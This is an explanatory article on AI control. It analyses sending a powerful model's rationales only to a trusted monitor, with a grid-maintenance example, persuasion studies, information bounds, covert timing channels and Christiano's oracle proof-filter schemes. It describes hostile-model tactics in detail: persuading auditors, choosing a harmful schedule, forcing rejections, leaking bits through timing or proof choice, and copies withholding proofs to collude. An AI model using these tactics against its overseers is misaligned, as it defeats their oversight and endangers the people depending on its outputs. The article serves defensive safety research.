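# Sending a powerful AI's explanations to automated monitors instead of to people

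## What the design is and why it was proposed

Sending a powerful AI's explanations to an automated monitor is a proposed safety measure for AI systems that advise people or control equipment. The powerful system gives an answer and a written explanation of its reasons. A weaker automated system, which the operators trust, reads the reasons and accepts or rejects the answer. People and machines receive the answer and the result of that check, but never the reasons. The aim is to use the reasons to check the answer without exposing anyone to a long message from a system that may argue better than its readers.

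A power grid operator, for example, has to take lines and transformers out of service for maintenance over the coming months, and its planners have drawn up 16 possible schedules. Some are worse than they look, because with the wrong line out in the wrong week, a region may be one fault away from a blackout. A powerful language model picks one schedule and explains its choice in 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that such models read and write), or roughly 1,500 English words. The choice then goes to the control-room staff or straight to an actuator, which is software or equipment that carries out a model's output in the world. In this case, the actuator would be the program that issues switching orders.

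The operator can route the reasons in three ways.

| Who gets the reasons | What staff and actuators receive | Who can check the reasons | Model-written prose that reaches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | "11" and the full text | Staff, and any monitor | About 1,500 words |
| No one | "11" | Nobody | None |
| A monitor only | "11" and the monitor's accept or reject | The monitor | None |

If no one gets the text, the staff have only a schedule number. To find out whether schedule 11 is sound, they would have to simulate the power flows for every week of it, and to find out whether it is the best, they would have to do the same for the other fifteen. They wanted the model to save them that work. The text makes checking easier because an engineer can go through it line by line. It might identify the two weeks with the tightest margins, give the expected loads, and explain why schedule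 4, the obvious choice, fails.

But the engineer is then reading 1,500 words from a system that selected every fact in them. If the model has a goal that the wrong schedule serves, or if its training merely rewarded it for sounding convincing, the text that should expose a bad choice is also the best means of persuading the staff to accept it. Monitor-only routing tries to avoid this by showing the full text only to the monitor, while the staff see only the model's chosen number and the monitor's verdict, such as "11, accept". The model still has some influence over the staff, because it picks the number and its text helps determine the verdict.

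### Terms

A *rationale* is any text in which a model gives reasons for its answer or action. It can be either working reasoning or a justification. *Working reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, is the text a model writes while reaching its answer, and it isn't written for a reader. A *justification* is an argument for an answer, written for a reader who must accept or reject it. In the grid case, the working reasoning might show the model trying schedule 4, finding an overloaded transformer in week nine, going back, and trying again. A justification would argue for schedule 11 and could omit the overload in week nine.

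Training also treats working reasoning and justifications differently. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes working reasoning as a private space in which the model learns that it can think whatever it likes without punishment. A justification is meant to persuade someone, and it may have no connection to how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), one model answered exam problems and a different model wrote justifications for the answers. Readers rated those justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the answering model's actual working reasoning.

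A *monitor* is a program or model that automatically inspects a model's output and returns a *verdict*, which is either a score or a decision to accept or reject. A *trusted monitor* is one that its operators have reason to believe is not working against them. It is usually weaker than the model it checks, and this is often part of the reason to trust it, because a less capable system is less able to scheme without its operators noticing.

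Calling a monitor "trusted" means only that it is not hostile, not that it is competent. A pocket calculator is trusted in this sense, though it cannot assess a maintenance schedule. A language model that honestly tries to judge the case for number 11 can overlook week nine, or be persuaded by a fluent argument, and still return "accept". Competence stops being a concern only when the rationale is something like a formal proof, which a fixed program can check completely, and few arguments about maintenance take that form.

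### Where the idea came from

In the early 2010s, before today's text-writing AI systems, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examined the danger of an AI manipulating people through text. Its author, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used "oracle" to mean a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and that people can reach only through text messages. Confinement prevents most physical escapes, but the oracle can still use social engineering, which Armstrong considered its most dangerous tool. It could find the arguments, offers and weak points that would get a particular person to give it power or access. His evidence for this was thin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had played the part of a confined AI against people who stood to gain $10 if they kept him in, and he had persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts.

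Armstrong proposed limiting the oracle's replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It would then need far longer to mount such an attack, though he conceded that the content of its answers could still push people in a direction of its choosing. The limit also prevents the oracle from giving its reasons. To check whether it was honest, Armstrong suggested testing a random sample of its past answers, on questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. This works, but it excludes the questions for which people would most want a system more capable than they are.

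AI-control research looks for ways to use capable models safely even if they work against their operators. It later made weaker, trusted monitors a standard part of its designs. OpenAI, for example, describes "trusted but weaker monitors" that oversee stronger and possibly untrusted systems. Such a monitor, placed between the oracle and its questioners, can read the reasons that people no longer see.

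### What AI-written argument does to people

The evidence for keeping the rationale away from people now extends beyond five rounds of role-play. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a current AI model or a human as a partner, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

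The AI beat every group of people: ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and 56 elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, and they had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 14.7 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity.

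Length mattered a great deal. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full length and about 12 under the limit. Across the thirteen groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had expected a result like this because claim counts had already predicted persuasion in earlier, larger experiments. *How do AI models persuade?* describes those experiments, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with partners on 19 models and over 76,000 participants.

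The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and the share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05). In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated the arguments of an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory higher than those of an AI that argued against one (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since participants had picked theories they already half believed.

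The grid case is close to these conversations in volume but differs in other respects. The median conversation had six turns, so the AI wrote about 1,750 words, slightly more than the rationale for schedule 11. A rationale, however, cannot answer objections as they come up. Control-room engineers know their subject, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The models were also instructed to persuade, which a planning model would not normally be. Hackenburg and colleagues name influence over the people who audit AI systems as one of the risks, but they did not test it. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they surveyed again five to ten months later, but that is too slow to help someone who has to approve a schedule the same afternoon.

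A short summary of the rationale may not work as a compromise. The length-limited AI wrote messages of about 55 words, or some 350 in a whole conversation. The limit removed its advantage over skilled humans, but it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who had moved opinion by 9.7 points.

### What people gain from reading the reasons

People often make less use of an AI's reasons than one would expect, which reduces what is lost by withholding them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right three times in four. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a result that only just reached significance. The whole gain came from people following right advice more often (74.6% of cases with an explanation, 69.9% without).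 They overrode wrong advice slightly less often with an explanation (37.7% against 40.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. Agreeing more often helps when the adviser is usually right, but it doesn't protect people from a model that has picked schedule 11 because that schedule is bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports much the same pattern, with reliance on wrong predictions rising at least as much as reliance on right ones and no meaningful gain in accuracy.

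Palod and colleagues studied readers who, like anyone supervising a much more capable system, cannot work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of text beside the answers.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
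|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Working reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the working reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that working reasoning and one-sided justifications both persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this for justifications, but less well for working reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by some fifteen points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. That looks more like help than mere persuasion. Each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements, so differences of a few points mean little. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but even then they accepted nearly half of them.

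*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for human readers. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%, and overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanation, compared with 48.5% without it and 60% for the AI alone. There were only 20 people in each group, but the effect is large. On visual puzzles, the same team found that explanations gave no gain in accuracy over the bare answer. A likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything the reader needs to check each step of the explanation. An engineer can check only part of the case for schedule 11 this directly. They can look up a transformer's rating, but they cannot confirm a power-flow simulation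 by reading about it.

The engineer can get some of what they need from sources other than the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, found that the underlying evidence mattered most to participants whether or not they also saw an explanation. Grid staff could likewise see the load forecasts and equipment ratings while only the monitor receives the model's rationale.

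They would still lose the chance to catch plain mistakes, which people are good at. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in otherwise correct reasoning and asked 50 participants to find it. When the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and raised few false alarms. Nobody had written those texts to hide anything, so the result applies hardly at all to deception, but honest mistakes can black out a region too. An engineer who would have spotted a wrong transformer rating in the rationale never sees the rationale, so the monitor has to catch the error instead.

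## How much still reaches people and machines

The powerful model can still influence people and machines through whatever the monitor lets out. The *channel* from the model to a recipient is everything by which the model can affect that recipient. Its size is measured in bits and depends only on how many different things the recipient might receive. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message chosen from N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits, so the limit is 1 bit for a choice between two messages and 4 bits for a choice among 16, and each doubling of N raises it by one bit.

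### The grid example in bits

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens picks one at each step, so each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The 2,000-token rationale for schedule 11 therefore carries up to about 33,200 bits. Readable prose carries far less than this maximum because it is much more predictable than a random sequence of tokens.

Under monitor-only routing, the staff see one of 16 schedule numbers, or the word "withheld" if the monitor rejects the model's choice. These 17 outcomes carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, which is about 8,000 times less than the full text. Showing the number of a rejected schedule beside the rejection would raise the total to 32 outcomes, or at most 5 bits. This adds less than one bit, but it would show the staff an answer that the monitor had rejected.

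Nobody can get around this limit by studying the output more cleverly. Let R be the rationale, Y the released output, and Z whatever people conclude or do after seeing it. If R can affect Z only through Y, a basic theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

I(R; Z) ≤ I(R; Y) ≤ log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits.

Here I(R; Z) is the mutual information of R and Z, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. In words, people cannot learn more about the rationale than the released output carries. All the rationales that the model could have written fall into 17 groups, one for each possible output, and the staff learn only which group the actual one belongs to. Engineers already know some of what the rationale mentions, such as the load forecasts, and for them the limit applies to what they learn beyond that. The limit also protects the staff, because a paragraph that the model wrote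 to win them over can change their behaviour only by changing which of the 17 outputs they see.

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a rare but important message. Suppose the model picks schedule 11 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and schedule 4 in the remaining one. The choice then carries about 0.01 bits on average, even if schedule 4 blacks out a region. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, describes a similar case from computer security, in which a system leaks an entire cryptographic key one time in eight. By the average measure, seven-eighths of the key stays hidden. Counting possible outputs avoids this problem. For systems whose inputs fully determine their output, Mestel proves that the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs a recipient could see, however rarely some of them occur.

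### Why the format does most of the work

A narrow format is still needed even with a good monitor. Suppose the model answers in free text of up to 200 tokens, about 150 words, and the monitor blocks anything suspicious. There are roughly 10^1000 possible texts of that length, so the answer can carry up to about 3,320 bits. A monitor that rejects 99.9% of them leaves 10^997, which removes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. To get down to 4.1 bits, it would have to reject all but 17 texts.

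Filtering can still help, because the texts it removes may be the ones that matter. But the monitor has to recognise those texts, and a model more capable than the monitor has an enormous number of other texts to choose from. Limiting the model to a list of 16 permitted answers does not depend on the monitor recognising which texts matter.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a restricted format protects a language model from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a product review or a bug report. One model reads the untrusted text and a second model takes the actions. The first can pass the second only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from lists that the designer wrote beforehand. Successful attacks fell from 31.7% to zero in online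 shopping and from 63.0% to zero in calendar scheduling, with no loss of performance in either task. In software repair they fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute that drop to lost context, since file numbers, line numbers and categories poorly convey what a bug report explains in prose.

Each test used a single attack text. That would be weak evidence for a filter, but here the protection comes from the format, which has no room for an instruction. The format can still carry a wrong line number, and Jacob and colleagues concede that their method does not stop deception. Similarly, "11" fits the grid operator's format whether or not schedule 11 is sound.

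Numbers need limits as well. An ordinary 64-bit number carries up to 64 bits, enough for eight typed characters, and a whole number of unlimited size can encode any text. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of their lists to prevent this kind of decoding. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds the limit into the system's rules. It ranks types of output by capacity, from true-or-false at the bottom, through a choice from a list, to free text at the top. An operator can then let a true-or-false answer drawn from untrusted text feed into a consequential action, because it exerts at most 1 bit of influence, while barring free text from the same source.

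### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) presents a safety argument based on the narrow format. Its "low-bandwidth oracle" may answer only from a list L, from which its operators have removed anything that could lead to its escape from confinement. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume the worst about the AI: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above every other outcome, and that at least one possible message would let it escape. The oracle is safe because L contains no such message. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a similar one-bit filter for solutions that a program can check.

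When nobody can write out the answers in advance, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the size of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only messages shorter than that. They give no method for estimating it. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a loose upper limit on K for political persuasion, because their length-limited AI changed people's opinions with about 350 words per conversation, or at most about 7,800 bits. Much shorter messages may work too, and K also depends on the reader, since a single command is enough for a machine that obeys commands.

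The grid example meets the assumptions only in part. The planners wrote all 16 permitted schedules before the model saw them, so none can contain an argument or a hidden instruction. But the planners do not know that all 16 are safe to carry out. If they did, a hostile choice could cost them some money but little else, and they would hardly need a monitor. The list keeps persuasive text away from the staff, but the model could still pick a schedule that causes a blackout.

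Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the AI's reward is episodic, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. The same can happen with two oracles. In their example, operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both gain when someone reads it. No output format can guarantee episodic goals, which depend on how the developers trained the system and whether the training worked.

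Some answers also make themselves true. If an oracle names the share likely to rise most, investors may buy it and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Questions about maintenance schedules come fairly close to this, though neighbouring grid operators who hear about schedule 11 might arrange their own outages around it, which would make the other schedules worse.

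Their paper also contains a design that allows answers of any length and tries to remove the AI's motive to persuade. With a small probability, the operators hide an answer from everyone, and an automated system scores it once the outcome is known. The AI gets a reward only in those cases, so it gains nothing by writing for human readers. In a small simulation, a neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, and published forecasts changed those profits. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed above zero on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts. That error is acceptable for many questions. The larger difficulty is that the design relies on the AI pursuing only its reward, and it works only for questions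 that an automated system can eventually score.

### Repeated queries

The limit of 4.1 bits applies to a single query. If the grid operator consults the model 1,000 times, with 16 schedules to choose from each time, the staff receive up to about 4,090 bits. That is as much as 246 tokens of free text, or about 185 words. An engineer won't find an argument in a column of schedule numbers, because decoding one requires a code shared by sender and reader. Even without a code, the choices can have a cumulative effect, for instance if every schedule the model picks happens to postpone work on the same ageing transformer.

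Operators can ask many questions that get short answers or fewer questions that get detailed ones. A reply of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries 1.6 bits, while three digits of a probability carry about 10, as much as six such replies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that the more detailed answer raises the risk but may save follow-up questions. In the same paper, Armstrong suggests resetting the AI after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan from forming. Resetting doesn't change the bit count, but a model then has more difficulty spreading one message over many answers.

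How fast the total grows depends on the rules of the interaction. Mestel shows that in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the flow of information grows either in proportion to the number of rounds, which he regards as dangerous, or only with its logarithm, which he regards as safe. The grid system grows in proportion, because each query adds a new choice among 17 outcomes. Growth is logarithmic if the model can only set off an alarm once, after which the operator shuts it down. Over 1,000 rounds, the alarm can go off in any one round or not at all, which makes 1,001 outcomes, or about 10 bits in total. Suspending the model after its first rejected answer gives the operator part of this benefit, but the accepted answers before that point still carry 4 bits each.

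### Response timing

The calculation so far assumes that the rationale can affect people only through the released output. In practice, the rationale can also affect when an answer arrives. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, first posed the general problem of running a program so that it cannot pass information out. Security researchers now call a route that nobody intended for communication a covert channel. Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that transmits information through the timing of events.

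Commercial AI services unintentionally leak information about users' conversations. They encrypt their replies but usually stream them piece by piece, so an eavesdropper on the network can record the size and timing of each encrypted packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on such records to tell whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering or about one of 11,716 unrelated topics. For 17 of 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without false alarms. Packet sizes alone were enough in most cases. For GPT-4.1 nano, timing alone reached 84.0% and sizes alone 91.0%. Random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting dummy packets each weakened the attack without stopping it.

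Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found similar leaks across 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier used packet metadata to identify which model had replied (97.7% accuracy across ten models) and which kind of prompt the user had sent (76.7% accuracy across six kinds). Guessing would give 10% and about 17%.

Grid staff do not record packets, but they can see when an answer arrives. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work that used total response time to estimate roughly how many tokens a model had written, and from that to infer a sensitive property of the request, such as the language of a translation. In the grid system, a longer rationale takes the model longer to write and the monitor longer to read. If the answer can arrive at any second within ten minutes, its arrival time alone can carry log₂ 600, or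 about 9.2 bits, more than twice as much as the schedule number. Costa and colleagues' security guarantee does not cover timing or packet length.

In maintenance planning, the operator can easily fix this by releasing every result at a set time, such as five o'clock, and treating a late answer as "withheld". Commercial services can't easily do this because their users want to see text appear at once. A system that has to respond to a fault within seconds can't easily do it either, because even a one-minute delay may do more harm than the leak.

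### What a monitor can pass on

A bare verdict releases the least information that is still useful, but staff may find it hard to work with. The table gives several alternatives for the grid example. The planning period is 26 weeks, and the bit counts are the maximum that one query can carry.

| What people receive | Bits | What they can do with it | What they give up or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule number or "withheld" | 4.1 | Use the schedule or ask again | They cannot contest the verdict or learn from it |
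| The same, with one of 20 fixed reasons for withholding | 5.2 | See what kind of fault the monitor found | They don't know where the fault is |
| The same, with the reason and the week | 9.1 | Check the alleged fault themselves | They get no reasons for accepted schedules |
| A schedule number and a score from 0 to 100 | 10.7 | Decide how much checking to do | They may trust a precise number too much |
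| A schedule number and a 100-token summary of the rationale | About 1,700 | Learn the main considerations | The model's arguments reach them in short form |
| A schedule number and 500 tokens of the monitor's own reasons | About 8,300 | Dispute individual steps | The monitor may repeat arguments that fooled it |

If the monitor gives only a verdict, an engineer who believes it has wrongly rejected a good schedule has no stated reason to dispute. If the message is "Withheld: transformer overload, week nine", the engineer can use the transformer's rating and the forecast for that week to show that the monitor was wrong. This message carries 5 more bits than the bare verdict, and the designer writes the wording in advance, so the powerful model can't influence it.

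A score shows staff how confident the monitor is but gives them nothing to dispute. Most of its 101 levels are unnecessary if staff only want to know whether to look more closely. Three bands for low, medium and high confidence would give that signal with 5.6 bits in all. Over repeated use, a developer who trains the powerful model on detailed scores also teaches it in detail what the monitor rates highly.

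Summaries widen the channel by a factor of hundreds. Some AI companies already show users a summary of their models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The monitor, which the operators trust, writes the summary, so the powerful model doesn't control all of those 1,700 bits. But a summary is useful only to the extent that it reflects the rationale, which the powerful model writes. If the case for schedule 11 rests on one false but striking claim, a faithful summary will repeat it. The same problem arises whenever the monitor writes its own reasons after reading the rationale.

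Operators can give staff a long explanation without releasing any more bits from the model if they produce it without using the rationale. Suppose a separate program receives only the released number and the operator's own forecasts, simulates the power flows for schedule 11, and prints 50 pages of results. By the data-processing inequality, those pages reveal nothing about the rationale beyond what "11" already revealed, and the model cannot use them to pass on anything more. The engineers get figures that they can check and contest. But they don't get anything that only the model could supply, such as a reason for preferring schedule 11 to schedule 4 that no planner had thought of.

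That loss grows with time, because planners who read only verdicts can't learn to plan better from good explanations. They stay dependent on the system and become worse at noticing when it fails. An operator could store the rationales and let a separate team, with no authority over switching, read them after the season ends. The team would be exposed to the model's arguments, but it could compare each one with what had happened on the grid, and nobody would have to approve a schedule based on it.

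### Machines that carry out the answer

Keeping the rationale away from an ordinary actuator changes little, because arguments can't persuade a switching program and the risk comes from the answer. The exception is equipment controlled by a language model, where a sentence in the rationale may work as a command, much as the planted text did in the tests by Jacob and colleagues.

If the schedule number selects one of 16 switching programs that engineers have written and tested, the model's influence over the equipment is 4.1 bits. If the model writes the program, the whole program reaches the machine. A program of 5,000 tokens carries up to about 83,000 bits, two and a half times as much as the rationale the operator withheld. Requiring the monitor's approval reduces this amount no more than filtering reduces the amount free text can carry.

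A plan can carry a lot of information even if it doesn't look like text. A model that assigns each of 12 outages to any of 26 weeks has nearly 10^17 plans to choose from, so its choice can carry 56 bits, compared with 4 bits for a choice among 16 schedules. More important in practice, planners can examine 16 schedules in advance but not 10^17. Yet they may want a powerful model precisely so that it can choose freely, because the best plan may not be among the 16 they thought of. Jacob and colleagues faced the same tension in software repair. They restricted what the acting model could read but let it write a patch of any length, which makes sense when the suspect is a stranger who files a bug report but would not help if the suspect were the model itself.

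Programs can also carry messages to people. Engineers who inspect the code will read its comments and variable names, and a program can print messages on a control-room display. An operator who withholds the rationale but lets a commented program through has still delivered much of the rationale. Automatically stripping comments and renaming variables prevents most of this, but it doesn't limit the instructions the program can send to the equipment.

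### Whether a small message can do great harm

The bit count limits how much the model can say, but the harm depends on what people and machines are ready to do in response. One bit can black out a region if someone has connected it to the right switch. This objection is sound, and security researchers raised it about covert channels long before anyone applied it to AI. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone cannot show how vulnerable a system is, and they add a "small message criterion". *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of information, such as a leaked password, can compromise from those that only a high and continuous flow can.

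Limiting the number of bits does limit harm that depends on telling someone something they don't know. Mestel cites a result that researchers call the "miracle theorem". It applies to any situation in which a person chooses an action and receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on an unknown fact. A message about the fact can multiply the best expected payoff by at most 2^C, where C is the capacity of the channel in bits. For the grid output, that factor is 17. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) reports that some situation always reaches this cap, so no lower cap holds in general.

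The payoff can also be the harm an attacker achieves. An attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing a ten-digit access code. Seeing one output from a model that knows the code raises that chance to at most 17 in ten billion, which is still negligible. But nine outputs can convey the whole code, so the protection depends on limiting the number of outputs as well as the width of each.

The bound barely protects the operator from a bad choice of schedule, because any channel that lets the model name the best schedule also lets it name the worst. Suppose one of the 16 schedules leads to a blackout and the operator doesn't know which. A blind choice would hit it one time in 16, but a hostile model that knows which it is could pick it every time. That raises the risk by a factor of 16, just within the factor of 17 that the bound permits.

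The operator can reduce this kind of harm only by changing what the outputs lead to. Staff can simulate the 16 schedules for the worst single faults and remove any that fail before the model sees the list. They also have to make "withheld" safe, because the model can cause it by writing a rationale that the monitor is sure to reject. If a rejection means no maintenance, the model can let the lines wear out by failing every check. Using a default schedule that the planners chose removes that option. For schedules that nobody can rule out in advance, protection depends on the monitor's judgement of the rationale.

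## Proofs and solutions that a program can check

A monitor is most dependable when it is a fixed program and the rationale is a certificate, meaning a rationale that the program can check completely. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but if a model answers "83 and 97", a program can confirm it with one multiplication. The model's skill at argument makes no difference, because the program only multiplies the numbers and rejects any wrong pair.

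Using a fixed program as the checker therefore solves the problem of a monitor accepting bad reasons. But many questions have more than one correct answer, and a hostile model can still choose which one to give.

### Why a valid proof can still be dangerous

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagined a superhuman AI that wants to destroy human civilisation and can communicate only through a filter program controlled by its owners. The owners want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved statement about prime numbers. Christiano rejected a filter that lets through any valid proof and blocks everything else, because a valid proof can also contain an encoded threat or some other message that tricks people into giving the AI more power.

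A theorem usually has a vast number of valid proofs, because whoever writes the proof can reorder independent steps, rename quantities and add unnecessary steps. If a proof has 1,000 places where two steps could come in either order, it has 2^1000 valid versions, and the choice among them can carry 1,000 bits, as much as about 60 tokens of free text.

In Christiano's second plan, the AI gives its proof to the filter, which checks it, discards it and sends the owners only "found" or "not found". The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI gets at most one bit of influence per question.

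The AI could refuse to help, so the owners need to give it an incentive. Christiano supposed that they can either destroy the AI or release it somewhere it cannot affect people, and that it cares more about which of these happens than about anything else. He also gave a less fanciful version, in which the AI wants someone to press its reward button before its punishment button. The owners reward "found" and punish "not found". The AI cannot earn the reward by bluffing, because the filter reports "found" only after checking a proof. It can lie only by withholding a proof it has, and then the owners punish it.

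### Recovering a solution the model did not choose

If the answer is "found", the owners know that a proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, but they don't have the proof. Christiano's scheme recovers it with a series of further questions, each put to a fresh copy of the AI.

Suppose a puzzle has two valid solutions, the bit strings 0110 and 1011, and the owners know neither. They ask for a one-bit solution, then a two-bit one, then a three-bit one, and each time the answer is "not found". The fourth copy finds a four-bit solution. The owners then ask for a four-bit solution that starts with 0. The fifth copy gives 0110 to the filter, which reports "found". The sixth copy fails to find a solution that starts with 00, so the second bit must be 1. The seventh fails to find one that starts with 010, so the third bit must also be 1. The eighth finds that 0110 works, so the last bit is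 0. The owners have assembled the solution themselves from eight one-bit answers, four for the length and four for the bits.

They always end up with the shortest solution the copies can find and, among those of equal length, the first in numerical order. If the AI would rather they had 1011, it cannot bring that about by answering honestly. Christiano concluded that the AI had "exactly zero influence" over which solution came out, in a sense he found hard to formalise.

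The result may be harmful even if every copy is honest. Christiano gives the example of a cure for cancer. If almost all substances that cure cancer also kill people, then a cure will probably kill people even if nobody chose it for its side effects. The scheme protects only against a model that picks a rare dangerous solution from among many safe ones.

### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

Asking about every bit is far too slow for long proofs. Christiano counted two questions per bit, so at ten minutes per question, a proof of a trillion bits would take about 38 million years. He also sketched a faster method that needs about 80 questions, which would take just over 13 hours.

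The owners use the first 40 questions to find the proof's length. They start by asking for a proof of at most 500 billion bits, and learn from the answer which half of the range to search next. Because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, 40 halvings are enough to narrow the range to a single length.

The other 40 questions reduce the solutions of that length to one. The owners add random constraints, each of which about half of all possible strings satisfy. In the four-bit puzzle, one constraint might be that the first and third bits must differ, which 0110 satisfies and 1011 does not. If the owners toss a coin to decide whether those bits must differ or match, the remaining solution is random. For long strings, each constraint would involve the sum of randomly selected bits.

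With N solutions and k constraints, about N/2^k solutions remain. If there are 10,000 solutions, 13 constraints leave about one. The owners don't know N, so they find the right k by halving the range again. At each step, they ask for a solution that satisfies the first k constraints on their list. The right k is about log₂ N, which cannot exceed the length of the proof in bits, so this search also takes about 40 steps. An unlucky set of constraints can leave two solutions or none, but Christiano said that a careful version makes the chance of error negligible.

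For the last question, the filter releases the whole proof, as in the first plan, but now only one string can pass. The last copy can send that string or nothing, so it still has only two options. The content of the trillion bits depends on the theorem and the owners' coin tosses.

### Copies that withhold proofs

All of this assumes that each copy hands over a solution whenever it has one. In the four-bit puzzle, a single copy that withholds a solution changes the result.

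| Question | If every copy is honest | If the fifth copy withholds 0110 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Length 1, 2 or 3: not found | The same |
| 4 | Length 4: found | The same |
| 5 | Starts with 0: found | Starts with 0: "not found" |
| 6 | Starts with 00: not found | Starts with 10: found |
| 7 | Starts with 010: not found | Starts with 100: not found |
| 8 | Starts with 0110: found | Starts with 1010: not found |
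| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

The owners receive a valid solution and see no sign of interference. Only the fifth copy has to give up its reward.

The faster method is even more vulnerable. Suppose there are 10,000 solutions and the owners are searching for the right number of constraints between 0 and 31. Sixteen constraints probably leave no solutions, so they try eight, which leave about 39. If the copy asked for a solution under eight constraints withholds it, the search settles on seven, which leave about 78. The copy that answers the last question can then choose any of the 78 to send.

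Commenters on Christiano's post mainly disputed whether any copy would make this sacrifice. Yudkowsky argued that the copies could cooperate without any contact, because each can predict that the others are in the same position and will reason as it does. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested thinking of the copies as making one decision that determines what all of them do. The AIs need not share a goal. In one commenter's example, one AI wants paperclips and others want staples, buckets or spoons. They all withhold every proof except those that would help free a new AI, which would then pursue a compromise among their goals.

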